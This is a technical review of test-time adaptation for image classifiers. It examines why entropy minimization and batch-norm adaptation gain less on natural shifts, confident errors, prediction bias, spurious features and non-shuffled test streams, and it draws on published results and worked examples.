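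The ResNet-50 results of Marsden and colleagues allow the same subtraction for natural shifts. The entropy steps added 6.0 points on ImageNet-C, 2.9 on ImageNet-R and 4.1 on ImageNet-Sketch, or one and a half to two times as much on corruptions as on renditions and sketches. BN adaptation gained four to six times as much on corruptions, so entropy minimization favors them far less strongly.

Updating the normalization statistics and minimizing entropy interact. When Wang and colleagues kept the stored statistics and ran only the entropy steps, the error was higher than with the full method. Without the new statistics, the entropy steps probably have fewer correct predictions to reinforce.

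### Adapting on images that the model gets wrong

Wang and colleagues attributed Tent's success to confident predictions being more accurate. If that is the whole explanation, removing the images that the model already classifies correctly should remove most of the gain. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They split the images into a set for adapting and a held-out set for measuring accuracy. They then removed from the adapting set every image whose true class was among the model's top *k* guesses, and ran Tent for 1,000 steps on the rest. They did this for seven values of *k* from 1 to 50.

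Accuracy on the held-out images rose by 12.38 points when no images were removed from the adaptation set. It still rose by 10.50 points when every image the model initially classified correctly was removed (*k* = 1), leaving only images it had misclassified. With *k* = 10, it rose by 7.88 points. The images removed at *k* = 1 made up 45% of the set, and the model was more confident about them on average, with a mean entropy of 1.85 against 2.84 for the whole set.

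This result is less surprising because the parameters are shared. When the model mistakes a noisy photograph of one terrier breed for another, the image still changes γ and β, and that change may help the network handle noise in general. Performance on the held-out images depends on the combined change from all the adapting images, and each image's label matters only through its effect on that change.

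This result also qualifies the usual explanation for why a ResNet-50 stays at chance on ImageNet-A after pseudo-labeling, which is that all its initial predictions are wrong. Wrong predictions alone do not prevent a gain. But Press and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images, many of which the model already classified correctly, and all the images shared one kind of noise. On ImageNet-A, accuracy is measured on the misclassified images themselves, which have no disturbance in common.

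EATA and SAR skip uncertain images on the assumption that their predictions mislead the model. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which studies medical images, cites Press and colleagues in arguing that such images are not always harmful. The experiment supports that claim, since the images left in the set were mostly uncertain and still produced a gain. It does not show that skipping them is a mistake, and in Yu and colleagues' benchmark both methods were more accurate than Tent on ImageNet-C (48.3% for EATA and 45.9% for SAR, against 43.8%). Uncertain images seem to carry a usable signal, but a weaker or noisier one than confident images do.

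### Clusters that form and then drift

Press and colleagues attribute the gain to changes in the images' feature vectors (the input to the last layer). Entropy minimization pulls these vectors into tighter clusters and pushes the clusters apart. Accuracy improves as long as the clusters stay near where the training classes lie, and falls once they move away.

To test this, they adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent for 50,000 steps on three sets of corrupted images: ImageNet-C and two later ones, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC. They restricted the analysis to 16 broad classes, grouped the feature vectors into 16 clusters, and computed two measures. The Silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For one image it is

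$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and *b* the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. An image with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 scores 0.75. The other measure, which they call Shift distance, pairs each cluster center with the average feature vector of one class of clean images, choosing the pairs that make the distances smallest, and averages those distances.

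The Silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, while accuracy was improving and while it was falling. During the improvement, larger rises in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70), and the Shift distance hardly changed or sometimes shrank. During the decline, the Shift distance grew, and the faster it grew, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79). Drift away from the training classes therefore marks failure, whereas tighter clusters occur in both phases.

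In the same paper, Press and colleagues compare entropy minimization to expectation-maximization, a classical algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters. In their mixture-of-Gaussians simulation, the outcome depended on where the cluster centers started. When the centers started near the true ones, the points moved to the right clusters. When the centers started with an offset, the clusters looked good at first but ended up mixing the classes.

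The simulation suggests an explanation for the smaller gains on natural shifts. After new statistics have removed much of a corruption's effect, images may lie close enough to their own classes for clustering to group them correctly, while a sketch of a tortoise may start nearer to another class. The correlations of 0.70 and −0.79 don't test this explanation because they come only from corruption sets.

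Press and colleagues report one indirect result on natural shifts. A model with poor clusters should change more of its predictions during adaptation, so they counted changed predictions to estimate accuracy without labels. They used ImageNet-C's extra corruptions and clean images to fit the curve that converts this count into an accuracy. For a ResNet-50, the estimates were off by only 1.9 points on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch, which suggests that the link between poor accuracy and unstable predictions is similar for drawings and for noise. On ImageNet-A, the method overestimated accuracy by 21.6 points because too few of the model's wrong predictions changed during adaptation.

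Stable predictions can also be correct, which may explain why entropy has only a small effect on CIFAR-10-C. Press and colleagues found that, on average, only zero to five predictions changed per corrupted CIFAR-10 set. They call CIFAR-10 an outlier and cite earlier work in which Tent did not degrade even after 100 million CIFAR-10 images.

On CIFAR-100-C with Gaussian noise, Wang and colleagues found that BN adaptation moved a layer's features toward those of clean images. Tent moved them farther from the clean features but closer to those of a network that had adapted with the true labels. This result can hold alongside Press and colleagues' finding, which concerns the distance from clusters to class averages in the last layer. An image's features can move away from those of its own clean copy and still move toward the average of its class.

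### Two kinds of collapse

Rusak and colleagues derived a condition for avoiding collapse in 2021, but they used "collapse" to mean a different failure from the one in which the model comes to predict a single class. They wrote pseudo-labeling and entropy minimization as one loss with two temperatures. A temperature divides the logits before they are converted into probabilities, so a high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. The temperature τ<sub>t</sub> applies to the teacher's probabilities, which serve as labels, and τ<sub>s</sub> applies to the student's, which the loss trains.

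They then reduced the network to a linear two-class model and followed only its outputs on two images. Their question was when both outputs shrink to zero, at which point the model gives every image a 50–50 prediction. For one image with an input vector of length 1, ignoring the influence of the other image, an output *y* near zero changes under entropy minimization at the rate

$$\dot{y} = \frac{y}{4\tau_s}\left(\frac{2}{\tau_t}-\frac{1}{\tau_s}\right)$$

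The output grows away from zero if the bracket is positive, which requires τ<sub>s</sub> to be larger than half of τ<sub>t</sub>. With both temperatures at 1, as in Tent, the rate is *y*/4, the same as the two-class gradient gives at *p* = 1/2. Pseudo-labeling treats the labels as fixed during each step, which changes the 2 in the formula to 1, so τ<sub>s</sub> must be larger than τ<sub>t</sub>. Although this model is crude, adaptation in simulations on corrupted CIFAR-10 images switched from helping to hurting at about the same temperature ratios.

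The formula also predicts no change when a model trains on its own full set of probabilities, held fixed, at equal temperatures. Rusak and colleagues found almost no change on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, where these soft pseudo-labels gave an mCE of 60.1, compared with 60.2 for new statistics alone.

Ordinary entropy minimization satisfies the condition, so it should not shrink its outputs to zero. It can still fail badly, as Rusak and colleagues' tuning runs with a ResNet-50 show. The table gives mCE on the same four corruptions, where the baseline of using new statistics alone is 60.2.

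| Passes over the data | Entropy, learning rate 0.0001 | Entropy, 0.001 | Entropy, 0.01 | Robust pseudo-labeling, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 72.5 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 112.9 | 64.2 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 131.2 | 76.3 |

An mCE above 100 means the model makes more errors than AlexNet. At the middle learning rate, results are best after one pass and worsen with each later pass, which matches the rise and fall that Press and colleagues describe. At the highest rate, the robust loss slows the decline but does not stop it.

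The four-logit example also satisfies the temperature condition. Its outputs do not shrink to zero, yet the positive class takes over the whole batch. The condition therefore helps in choosing temperatures but does not prevent this takeover. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* summarizes a 2025 theoretical and experimental analysis that is closer to this failure. In it, Duan and colleagues found that the gradients of entropy minimization can occupy only a few directions, because many images in a batch produce nearly the same gradient. The shared bias is the extreme case because it has only one direction, and three of the four images push it the same way.

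### Entropy and energy

Recent theory asks whether low entropy is the right goal at all. Park, Won and colleagues, in *Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), compare it with a quantity called energy:

$$E = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A low energy means that the model treats the image as a likely one under what it has learned. Energy and entropy are linked through the logits by

$$E = -\sum_k p_k z_k - H$$

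As entropy goes to zero, the energy approaches the negative of the top logit, whatever that logit is. If one image has logits of 10 and 0 and another has logits of 5 and −5, their probabilities and entropy are the same, but their energies are about −10 and −5. Entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so minimizing it doesn't necessarily make the test images more likely under the model.

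Park and colleagues' method, ReTTA, adds a loss that lowers the energy around the test images and another that trains the model toward its own top class. They report better results than earlier entropy and energy methods across several kinds of shift. ReTTA still depends on the model's initial predictions. Training toward the top class reinforces them, and an image can be typical of what the model has learned even when its predicted label is wrong.

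*Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) argues that minimizing entropy mainly raises confidence, whereas an energy objective keeps confidence stable. Rusak and colleagues had already measured the rise in confidence. Adaptation increased the calibration error of a ResNet-50 from 2.3 to 10.6 averaged over ImageNet-C, and from 2.9 to 18.7 at severity 5.

Entropy can also fall without any useful change in the model. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two shortcuts: enlarging all the logits and aligning them toward one dominant class. Multiplying every logit by ten lowers the entropy without changing any prediction. Most test-time adaptation methods leave the last layer alone, but a larger γ in an earlier layer can still enlarge the features that the last layer receives. Press and colleagues had thought that growing logits matter little because the last layer is usually fixed, so their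 reasoning is incomplete. *ZeroSiam* finds both shortcuts more severe for weaker source models, whose gradients are less reliable.

Even two runs of the same method can reach nearly the same entropy but different accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) ran DeYO on zoom-blurred images at severity 5, one image at a time, with different random seeds. One run ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, and another with an entropy of 0.241 and an accuracy of 34.6%. Adapting to single images is unusually unstable, so the spread is probably smaller with ordinary batches. But entropy methods usually do well on zoom blur, and even there the final entropy did not show which run was less accurate.

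## When confident predictions are wrong

Entropy minimization and most of its variants assume that a model's low-entropy predictions are more often right than its high-entropy ones. Wang and colleagues supported this assumption with corrupted CIFAR-100 images. But the assumption can hold even when many confident predictions are wrong. If half of a model's confident predictions and a tenth of its unsure ones are right, a method that trains only on the confident images still learns from as many wrong labels as right ones. Natural shifts could widen the gap in gains by making confident predictions no more accurate than unsure ones, or by making most confident predictions wrong even though they are still more accurate than unsure ones.

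### How well confidence tracks correctness

Entropy can still be used to rank predictions by error rate under at least one severe natural shift. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026) studies a fake-news video detector applied to topics absent from its training data. The researchers doubted that evidence from images corrupted with noise and snow would carry over to such a shift, so they ran the unadapted detector on the new topics and sorted the videos into six groups by entropy. The error rate rose with entropy, as it does on corrupted images.

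Long adaptation can make confidence worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, even on corruptions. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) ran Tent for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10-C and measured this separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means no information. The adapted model's confidence had an AUROC of only 58.3%. The change in confidence since before adaptation reached 89.4%, because wrong predictions mostly lost confidence even though Tent pushes the model to become more confident in every prediction. All the images update the same parameters, so the majority's updates outweigh the minority's. The change in confidence should therefore fail as a signal when most predictions are wrong in the same way.

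Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct in some newer models. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) audits a common method for vision-language models, which makes many altered crops of an image and keeps those with the most confident predictions. On the errors that the audit classes as reducible, selecting crops by confidence was little better than chance at finding the trustworthy ones. The researchers warn against concluding that confidence is useless overall, as they did themselves before running a control.

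*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a language model that also takes images, only weakly predicted whether its answers about real-world photographs were correct. The paper also points out that an image classifier's "dog" output means the same thing for every image, so evidence accumulates over a stream of images, whereas confidence in answer A to one question gives no information about answer A to the next.

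### Infographics and quick drawings

The clearest failures on natural shifts are on ImageNet-D, where robust pseudo-labeling raised EfficientNet-L2's error on infographics and quick drawings but lowered it on the other four styles. Rusak and colleagues attribute the increases to poor pseudo-labels, since the model already had high error on both styles before adaptation.

That explanation fits quick drawings, where all three reported models got slightly worse, but not infographics. There, the only model that failed was the one with the most correct pseudo-labels at the start. An ordinary ResNet-50 improved despite a higher starting error, and the error of a ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images fell from 88.1% to 83.2%.

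Tuning settings on corruptions is unlikely to explain the smaller gains on natural shifts. As a control, Rusak and colleagues chose settings by cross-validation, leaving out one case at a time, and these gave worse results than the settings chosen on ImageNet-C's extra corruptions.

The ResNet-50 tended to name a picture's style instead of the object, such as "website" for an infographic, but not on real photographs. These predictions are sensible descriptions of the style, so a model can make them with confidence. The ResNet-50 still improved on clip art, sketches and infographics, so a model can improve despite some errors of this kind. The error analysis covers only a ResNet-50, and the collapse of EfficientNet-L2 on infographics remains unexplained.

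### When the background predicts the class

Two datasets isolate the case in which a model has learned the wrong feature. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds against water or land. In training, the background usually matches the bird, so a model can do well by relying on the background. In ColoredMNIST, the color of a handwritten digit matches its class in training but mostly contradicts it in the test set. On both, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and background (or color) where the model does worst.

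The table gives accuracy in percent from the paper in which Lee and colleagues introduced DeYO.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.2 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 20.1 |
| Tent | 83.0 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| SAR | 82.6 | 53.4 | 58.4 | 12.4 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 52.4 | 60.8 | 18.0 |
| DeYO | 87.4 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 67.4 |

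Tent barely changed average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy in the worst group by 10.8 points. EATA and SAR, which skip uncertain images, did no better. In the worst group, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy, which should have been the most accurate, had the lowest accuracy. Lee and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image drove the predictions. In their examples, the model assigned 100% confidence both to correct predictions, which depended mainly on the bird, and to wrong ones, which depended more on the background.

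Zhao and colleagues got a more favorable result for Tent on Waterbirds, where it lowered worst-group error from 29.1% to 24.2%. But they had chosen its settings using the test labels, and they warn that Tent and SHOT improve on Waterbirds only with this unrealistic advantage. T3A and test-time training gave more consistent improvements. On ColoredMNIST, even with settings chosen using the test labels, the best method lowered the source model's error only from 85.6% to 67.1%, which is still worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes.

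Lee and colleagues explain the failure with a linear model. It describes each image by a list of features *v*, such as shape and background, and computes the logit as a weighted sum of them. Lowering the entropy of one image changes the weights by a positive multiple of the logit times *v*. The gap between the average logits of the two classes then changes in proportion to

$$\hat{y}\; v \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

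where ŷ is the predicted class (+1 or −1) and μ<sub>+</sub> and μ<sub>−</sub> are the average features of each class in the test data. Lee and colleagues call an image harmful if this quantity is negative, since training on it brings the classes closer together.

Suppose shape and background each range from −1 (land) to 1 (water), and the model gives them weights of 1 and 3. In a test set where most water birds stand on land, μ<sub>+</sub> − μ<sub>−</sub> might be 1.0 for shape and −0.8 for background. The model predicts "water bird" for all four images below.

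| Image | Shape | Background | Logit | Prediction | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on open water | −0.2 | 1 | 2.8 | wrong | −1.0 |
| Clearly visible water bird on a shore | 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | right | +0.52 |
| Barely visible water bird on open water | 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 | right | −0.6 |
| Land bird shaped like a water bird, plain background | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | wrong | +0.6 |

The first two images have the same logit and therefore the same entropy, but adapting on one narrows the gap and adapting on the other widens it. Adapting on the third image does harm, even though the model's prediction is correct and the most confident of all. The model is wrong and unsure about the fourth image, yet adapting on it helps. The true label does not appear in the condition, which depends on whether the prediction relies on features that still go with the class in the test data.

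### Prediction bias

The errors on ImageNet-D and Waterbirds concentrate on particular classes, and *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* attributes collapse to this concentration. Before a shift, each class forms its own cluster of feature vectors, and the last layer draws boundaries between the clusters. A shift can push one cluster across a boundary into another, so the model predicts some classes too often before any adaptation starts. The paper calls this prediction bias. Most adaptation methods do not update the last layer, so the boundary stays fixed. Entropy minimization gives similar updates to images with similar features, so it tightens the merged cluster as if it were a single class.

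The paper measured the bias in a ResNet-50 with group normalization on hospital slides from Camelyon17 and on ImageNet-C. The table shows how often one class occurred and how often the model predicted it, in percent.

| Test data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital 2 to 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 2 to 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
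| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

During adaptation, a mild bias shrank at hospital 4, but a severe one spread to all predictions at hospital 5. Synthetic corruptions such as fog can cause the same failure. Fog looks like the steam of a geyser, and the model initially assigned a quarter of the foggy images to the geyser class.

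The paper's remedy, DSBR, weights each image's entropy by how rare its predicted class is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{x} \frac{H(x)}{K\,\hat{P}(\hat{y}(x))}$$

*B* is the batch size, *K* the number of classes, and P̂ a running estimate of how often the model predicts each class. If the model predicts that 85% of slides are normal, each of those gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.59 and each predicted tumor a weight of 3.33, so the two predicted classes have equal total weight.

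The next table compares the ResNet results on four kinds of medical image, averaged over pairs of training and test domains. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class. ROC-AUC is the same measure as AUROC, applied here to the scores for each class. With two classes, it is the chance that a random tumor image gets a higher tumor score than a random normal image.

| Dataset | Balanced accuracy: source, Tent, DSBR | ROC-AUC: source, Tent, DSBR |
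|---|---|---|
| Histopantum (tumors in four organs) | 86.6, 88.5, 89.9 | 94.1, 94.5, 93.9 |
| MammoBench (mammograms) | 59.4, 58.8, 62.7 | 61.3, 61.1, 62.6 |
| Camelyon17 (five hospitals) | 87.4, 87.9, 96.5 | 97.0, 93.9, 98.8 |
| GliomaMRI (brain tumor types) | 42.9, 44.3, 44.0 | 70.0, 67.8, 68.1 |

DSBR raised balanced accuracy by 4.2 points on average but ROC-AUC by only 0.2. Tent lowered ROC-AUC by 1.3. The paper attributes this to entropy minimization, which sharpens predictions indiscriminately. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, but ROC-AUC depends on the order of the scores, which gets worse when wrong predictions also become confident.

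On Camelyon17, the source model ranked the slides almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 97.0, but its balanced accuracy was only 87.4%. This suggests that most of its errors came from scores that had shifted across a fixed decision boundary, and DSBR corrected these. On MammoBench, the source model's ranking was poor, so there was much less to correct. Entropy minimization seems able to move misplaced clusters back but not to separate classes that the features no longer distinguish.

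### Choosing which images to learn from

The most common response to confident errors is to adapt on fewer images. EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), skips uncertain images, whose entropy is above a threshold, and repetitive ones, whose predicted probabilities are close to a running average of earlier predictions. It gives the remaining images more weight when their entropy is lower.

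The threshold is more permissive than the word "confident" suggests. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), which extends EATA, reports the best results with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5 times the maximum possible entropy. With 1,000 classes, a prediction split evenly among 15 of them still passes. Lower thresholds discard too many images. Rusak and colleagues saw the same trade-off in pseudo-labeling on ImageNet-C's extra corruptions. Requiring a top probability of at least 0.5 lowered the mCE of ordinary pseudo-labeling from 53.8 to 51.9. The threshold did not help with their robust loss, which already gives doubtful labels less influence; the mCE was 49.7 without it and 49.9 with it.

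Researchers disagree about why such filters work. Niu and colleagues, who proposed SAR, argued that a few images with very large gradients cause collapse and that entropy is a convenient way to find them. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* tested this by ranking images by their initial gradient and adapting on one range of the ranking at a time. The choice of range made almost no difference, both in cases where adaptation succeeded and in cases where it collapsed. The paper proposes that filters work by skipping images near the boundary, where entropy is highest and images from merged clusters gather. Skipping them leaves a gap that lets the clusters separate.

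DeYO also tests what a prediction depends on. It cuts the image into a four-by-four grid, shuffles the pieces, and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. If the probability of "water bird" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the prediction depended on the bird's shape, and DeYO keeps the image. If it falls only to 0.85, the background or texture was enough for the prediction, and DeYO skips the image. On Waterbirds, this test selected images better on its own than combined with an entropy threshold.

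The shuffling test adds less on ImageNet-C. Lee and colleagues applied both criteria to 50,000 images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, of which the model classified about 15% correctly. It was right on about 46% of the low-entropy images and 49.1% of the 4,966 that also passed the shuffling test. DeYO therefore adapts on about a tenth of the images, and the model mislabels about half of those, yet DeYO is among the best methods on this corruption.

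*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced DualTTA, a method designed to use more of the test set. It adds a second alteration, which imitates a change of style by randomly changing the mean and spread of an early layer's channels. If a prediction survives the change of style but not the shuffling, it is probably right, and DualTTA lowers its entropy. In the opposite case, the prediction is probably wrong, and DualTTA raises its entropy. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method used and, in brackets, the percentage of those that it used correctly.

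| Test set | EATA | SAR | DeYO | DualTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 16 (68) | 20 (62) | 19 (77) | 33 (82) |
| Office-Home | 30 (49) | 32 (59) | 32 (63) | 43 (79) |
| ImageNet-C | 12 (60) | 13 (63) | 14 (67) | 26 (77) |

The filters select images less accurately on Office-Home than on ImageNet-C. Half of the images that EATA kept on Office-Home had wrong predictions, compared with 40% on ImageNet-C. DualTTA's share of correct use is higher everywhere, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Raising the entropy of a wrong prediction counts as correct use, and most predictions on badly corrupted images are wrong, so even careless selection would often count as correct use.

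Better selection produced only modest gains on natural shifts. On Office-Home, Nguyen and colleagues measured 59.1% accuracy for both the source model and DeYO, 52.3% for EATA, 61.1% for Tent and 61.5% for DualTTA. Tent, which adapts on every image, beat the older filtering methods, EATA and DeYO. On PACS, the source model reached 72.3%, Tent 75.0% and DualTTA 76.0%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that predictions on these datasets often depend on texture or fine detail, in which case the shuffling test cannot separate good predictions from bad ones. Raising the entropy of likely errors added little on Office-Home, increasing DualTTA's accuracy from 61.1% to 61.5%.

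### Many solutions with the same entropy

Filtering cannot determine which feature the model ends up relying on. In the Waterbirds example, a model can become confident by giving more weight to either shape or background, and entropy falls in both cases. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* calls this underspecification. Its five runs of DeYO on zoom blur reached nearly the same entropy but differed by up to 12 points in accuracy. They also ended with different normalization parameters, each about 0.92 from the source model and about 0.51 from one another on average.

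The paper therefore adapts several copies of the normalization parameters at once, penalizes similarity between them, and averages their predictions. The most effective version penalizes copies whose entropy responds in the same way to small changes in the image, so that they learn to depend on different parts of the input. The method gained 3 to 4 points over earlier methods on mixed corruptions and 2 to 3 points with one image at a time. Averaging separately adapted copies without the penalty provided part of this gain. Averaging reduces the risk of a bad run, but it cannot help if every copy relies on the background.

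### Gains from wrong predictions

Press and colleagues removed every image that the model classified correctly and still kept most of Tent's gain. This is the strongest evidence that adaptation doesn't need correct predictions. They found similar results when they removed images based on their initial entropy instead. DeYO's success with labels that are half wrong also suggests that correct predictions aren't necessary.

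Confident images still help more than uncertain ones. *SPeaR* (2026), which proposes a method that adjusts a model's internal representations, removed the most confident images from CIFAR-10-C in stages. Error rose at each stage for both EATA and the proposed method, but more slowly for the proposed method.

The experiment by Press and colleagues used Gaussian noise at severity 3, the same corruption on which *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* found almost no prediction bias. The model made many errors, but it spread them over the 1,000 classes, and no class received more than about 0.2% of the images. When wrong labels are spread this widely, their effects on the model largely cancel, leaving the effect of what the images have in common, the noise. When the model labels a quarter of the images "geyser", the errors push it in the same direction and add up. The two studies used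 different versions of the ResNet-50, so the match is suggestive but not exact.

Adaptation can therefore succeed even when the model misclassifies the images it adapts to, as long as the errors are not concentrated in a few classes and the features behind the predictions still separate the classes in the test data. Noisy images usually meet both conditions once the normalization statistics are corrected. Waterbirds fails the second condition. Clip art and infographics may fail the first, because a ResNet-50 tends to classify them as "comic book" and "website", but nobody has measured how strong this bias must be before it outweighs the gain from adaptation.

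Counting a model's predictions per class requires no labels, so prediction bias is easy to detect if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, the count is ambiguous. If a model labels 85% of a wildlife camera's pictures as deer, it may have a severe prediction bias, or most of the pictures may show deer.

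## Test streams that are not shuffled

A wildlife camera that photographs almost nothing but deer differs from a benchmark in how often each class occurs, and usually also in the order of its images. Most of the results so far come from test sets that experimenters shuffled, so each batch held a random mix of classes. In use, inputs often form a non-i.i.d. stream, in which neighboring images tend to share a class. (A shuffled stream is i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed".) A car on a highway passes mostly other cars, while a car downtown passes more pedestrians. For BN adaptation, a non-i.i.d. order can turn a gain of about 20 points on corrupted images into a loss of about 30.

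### How the class mix misleads normalization

Burns and Steinhardt explain the loss with one feature and two classes. The feature is around −2 for one class and around +2 for the other, with a variance of 1 in both, and the classifier predicts by the sign. When the classes are equally common, the mean is 0 and the classifier is wrong on about 2% of inputs. If seven eighths of the test inputs belong to the class at −2, the mean becomes

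$$\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot(-2)+\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 2 = -1.5$$

The inputs of each class look the same as before, and the unadapted classifier still misclassifies only 2% of them. BN adaptation adds 1.5 to every value to bring the mean back to 0. The common class is now centered around −0.5, so about 31% of its inputs fall on the wrong side of zero. The rare class moves to +3.5, where almost none of its inputs are misclassified. Total error rises to about 27%. Correcting the variance as well doesn't change the error, because rescaling around zero preserves every sign.

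BN adaptation exactly undoes a change of scale and offset that all images share, but a change in the class mix also shifts the mean and variance it uses. If every input belongs to the class at −2, re-centering moves that class onto the decision boundary, and half of the predictions are wrong.

Burns and Steinhardt found the same effect on CIFAR-10-C. They kept only some of the ten classes in the test data but let the network predict any of the ten. Accuracy after BN adaptation fell as they removed classes, from 83.6% with all ten to below 50% with only one.

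The damage came mainly from the deep layers. When Burns and Steinhardt kept the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 batch-normalization layers, accuracy stayed high even with one class. Keeping them in the first layers did not help. They reason that early layers respond to edges and colors, which all classes share, while the mean of a deep channel depends on which classes are present. The difference between early and late layers was smaller on TinyImageNet-C. Since corruptions mostly require changes in early layers, re-estimating only the early statistics looks like a simple compromise.

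### The same images in a different order

To study order separately, researchers rearrange a benchmark. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) divided the stream into time slots and split each class's images among them in random proportions. The proportions came from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter (δ or α, depending on the paper) controls how even the proportions are. A large value gives every slot a similar share of each class, while a small value, such as *NOTE*'s default of 0.1, puts most of a class's images in a few slots, which vary from class to class. Joining the slots gives a stream in which classes come in bursts and may return later. ImageNet-C has too few images per class for this procedure, so *NOTE* sorted it by class instead.

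The table shows their top-1 errors in percent for a ResNet-18 (a smaller version of the ResNet-50) at severity 5, with batches of 64. Both orders contain the same test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
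| BN adaptation | 21.6 | 73.4 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 40.3 | 66.9 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 44.3 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 97.0 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

The source model classifies each image separately, so its error does not depend on the order of the images. On CIFAR-10-C, BN adaptation gains 20.7 points on the shuffled stream and loses 31.1 on the correlated one. Tent and CoTTA, which also replace the stored statistics, do no better on the correlated stream. BN adaptation still gains 1.6 points on correlated CIFAR-100-C, probably because a batch drawn from 100 classes remains more mixed than one drawn from 10.

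Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. In a Dirichlet stream with a parameter of 0.01, BN adaptation raised the error from the source model's 7.8% to 77.8%. With a parameter of 1, which mixes the classes much more, it raised the error from 6.5% to 18.2%. On correlated CIFAR-10-C, it raised the error from 44.3% to 79.9%. The class mix can therefore ruin the predictions even when there is no corruption.

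The order of the test images cannot explain why test-time adaptation gains less on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet-C. All three datasets have equal numbers of images per class, and the usual comparisons shuffle them. The class mix may lower the gain on ImageNet-R, which has only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but BN adaptation gains even less on ImageNet-Sketch, which has all 1,000. Order matters more for how much of the gain on corruption benchmarks carries over to real use.

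Gong and colleagues also tested streams in their original order. On KITTI, which consists of video frames from a moving car, they added synthetic rain, and BN adaptation raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%. For HARTH, they trained a model to recognize activities from motion sensors on the backs of 15 people and tested it on sensors worn on the thighs of seven others. BN adaptation raised its error from 62.6% to 68.6%. On ExtraSensory, which contains smartphone recordings of everyday activity, the error rose from 50.2% to 56.0%. These streams have no shuffled version for comparison, so some of the loss may come from the shift itself, especially on HARTH, where the sensor moved to another part of the body.

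### Methods that gain from the order

Some methods do better on a correlated stream than on a shuffled one. One is *MEMO* (2021), which adapts to altered copies of each image. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, its episodic version had an error of 12.7% on correlated CIFAR-10-C, compared with 44.3% for the source model. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, its error was 0.1%.

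A detail of Zhao and colleagues' implementation explains MEMO's success on unshuffled streams better than their own suggestion, which is that MEMO focuses on individual images. To treat all methods alike, they summed MEMO's gradients over each batch and updated the parameters once. If 60 of 64 images are ships and the model recognizes most of them, the shared update makes "ship" more likely for every image, which is correct for 60 of them. MEMO keeps the stored normalization statistics, so the class mix does not distort its features, and the reset removes the bias toward ships before the next batch arrives. If the focus on individual images were the whole reason, the order of the images would not matter, yet the same method had an error of 38.1% on shuffled CIFAR-10-C.

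Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Zhao and colleagues also used the test labels to choose how many steps to take on each batch, which would favor a method that can assign a whole batch to its most common class. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the order of the stream rather than from repairing the corruption.

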